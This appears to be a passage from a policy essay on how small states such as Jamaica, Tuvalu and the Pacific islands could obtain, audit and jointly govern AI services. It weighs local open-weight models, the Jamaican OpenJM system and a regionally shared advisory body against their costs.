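Staff are likely to cost more than the equipment. One technician on $60,000 a year costs more than 12 times as much as 20 subscriptions, and the arrangement may fail if that person emigrates. Paying a trusted host avoids most of this work, but the host can raise its prices or receive a government order, just as the original provider could.

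Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The ministry can run one on its own machines without sending data to China, but the model would keep any slant it learned in training. Because the ministry's copy would not change, bias tests would stay valid for longer, and an auditor could put the same question to the same model five years later. By then, the model's knowledge would be five years out of date. The ministry would also have no provider to blame for a mistake.

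### OpenJM in Jamaica

Jamaica has twice as many people as the usual limit for a small state, so its experience is an optimistic guide to what small states can do. In August 2026 a private company there, Crimson Tide AI, launched OpenJM, an AI system adapted for Jamaican users and later for the wider Caribbean. Its founder, Anu El, told the Jamaica Gleaner that the project needed about $2.5 million from founders and private investors. El's main concern was that foreign systems process and store Jamaicans' data abroad.

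The cost comes to about 84 cents for each Jamaican, but the same total would be more than $200 for each person in Tuvalu. Crimson Tide kept the cost this low by modifying publicly available AI technology instead of training a model from scratch, so whoever built that technology made some of the choices that shape OpenJM's answers.

OpenJM also doesn't solve the problem of sparse statistics. "Whatever Google finds is what OpenJM will find," El said, adding that businesses and institutions would have to contribute data they control. A finance ministry could contribute its own accounts, but it could equally give them to a foreign system.

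A local company is easier to hold to account in one respect, because Jamaica's courts and parliament have authority over it. But its investors want a return, and a government that has praised a national product may be embarrassed to drop it. UNESCO found that Jamaica had no procurement rules for AI, so a ministry that wanted to buy OpenJM would have to work out for itself how to compare it with foreign rivals.

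### A shared regional service

Shareef thinks no island nation of a few hundred thousand people will ever be able to audit a leading AI model alone, and recommends that governments share technical bodies and bargain together. Devpolicy Blog's *Bridging the divide* (2025), by David Hua and Peter Brimble, supports a Pacific Islands AI Technical Assistance Facility, which would help governments write AI strategies, update their laws, work together and train people. Brimble chairs the institute that proposed the facility. The proposal does not include a shared AI system, and in July 2025 the Pacific had no regional body dedicated to AI.

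Sharing would reduce the cost of expertise more than the price of AI. Twelve ministries with 20 accounts each would spend $57,600 a year, which is still very little to a global provider. But three specialists who tested models and read contracts for all 12 would cost $180,000 a year, or $15,000 per country if split equally. Tuvalu would pay $1.25 per person instead of the $15 it would pay to employ them by itself. Fiji, with more than 900,000 people, would pay less than two cents per person. The smallest members might therefore want shares based on population, and the larger members might then want more votes.

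Existing regional bodies offer two ways to govern such a service. The first is used by the IMF's regional centres, such as CARTAC, where a steering committee of member governments, donors and the IMF guides the centre's priorities, while the IMF hires and supervises the experts. This would be the easier model to start with, because outsiders already know how to fund it. But donors would have a say in what the AI service worked on, and the service might shrink when donors' budgets fell. If Australia paid for a Pacific service, members might hesitate to use it to prepare for trade talks with Australia.

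The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank gives its members more control. It issues a common currency for six independent countries and two British territories, Anguilla and Montserrat, which together have more than 600,000 people. A council with one minister from each government oversees monetary policy, and each government also appoints a director to the bank's board. The bank's reserves earn most of the income that lets it pay for specialists whom few members could afford alone. An AI service would have no such income, so its members would have to pay for it every year.

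Members of a shared advisory service can have different interests even if they have equal votes. Suppose a cruise line will bring 100,000 passengers a year to one of two islands, and both charge $10 per passenger. A shared adviser serving the region would tell both islands to hold their price, so that whichever island the line chose would earn $1 million. But the island that expects to lose at equal prices would do better to offer $9 and earn $900,000. If both ministries asked the same service for advice, it would have to decide whether it worked for each island or for the region, and keep each island's bid secret from the other.

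A single member could not dismiss the shared service's staff. It would have to persuade the others or withdraw, and withdrawing might mean losing its only AI specialists. The founding agreement could make withdrawal easier by letting each government take its records with it, keep using the shared tests for a year and buy its AI subscriptions separately.
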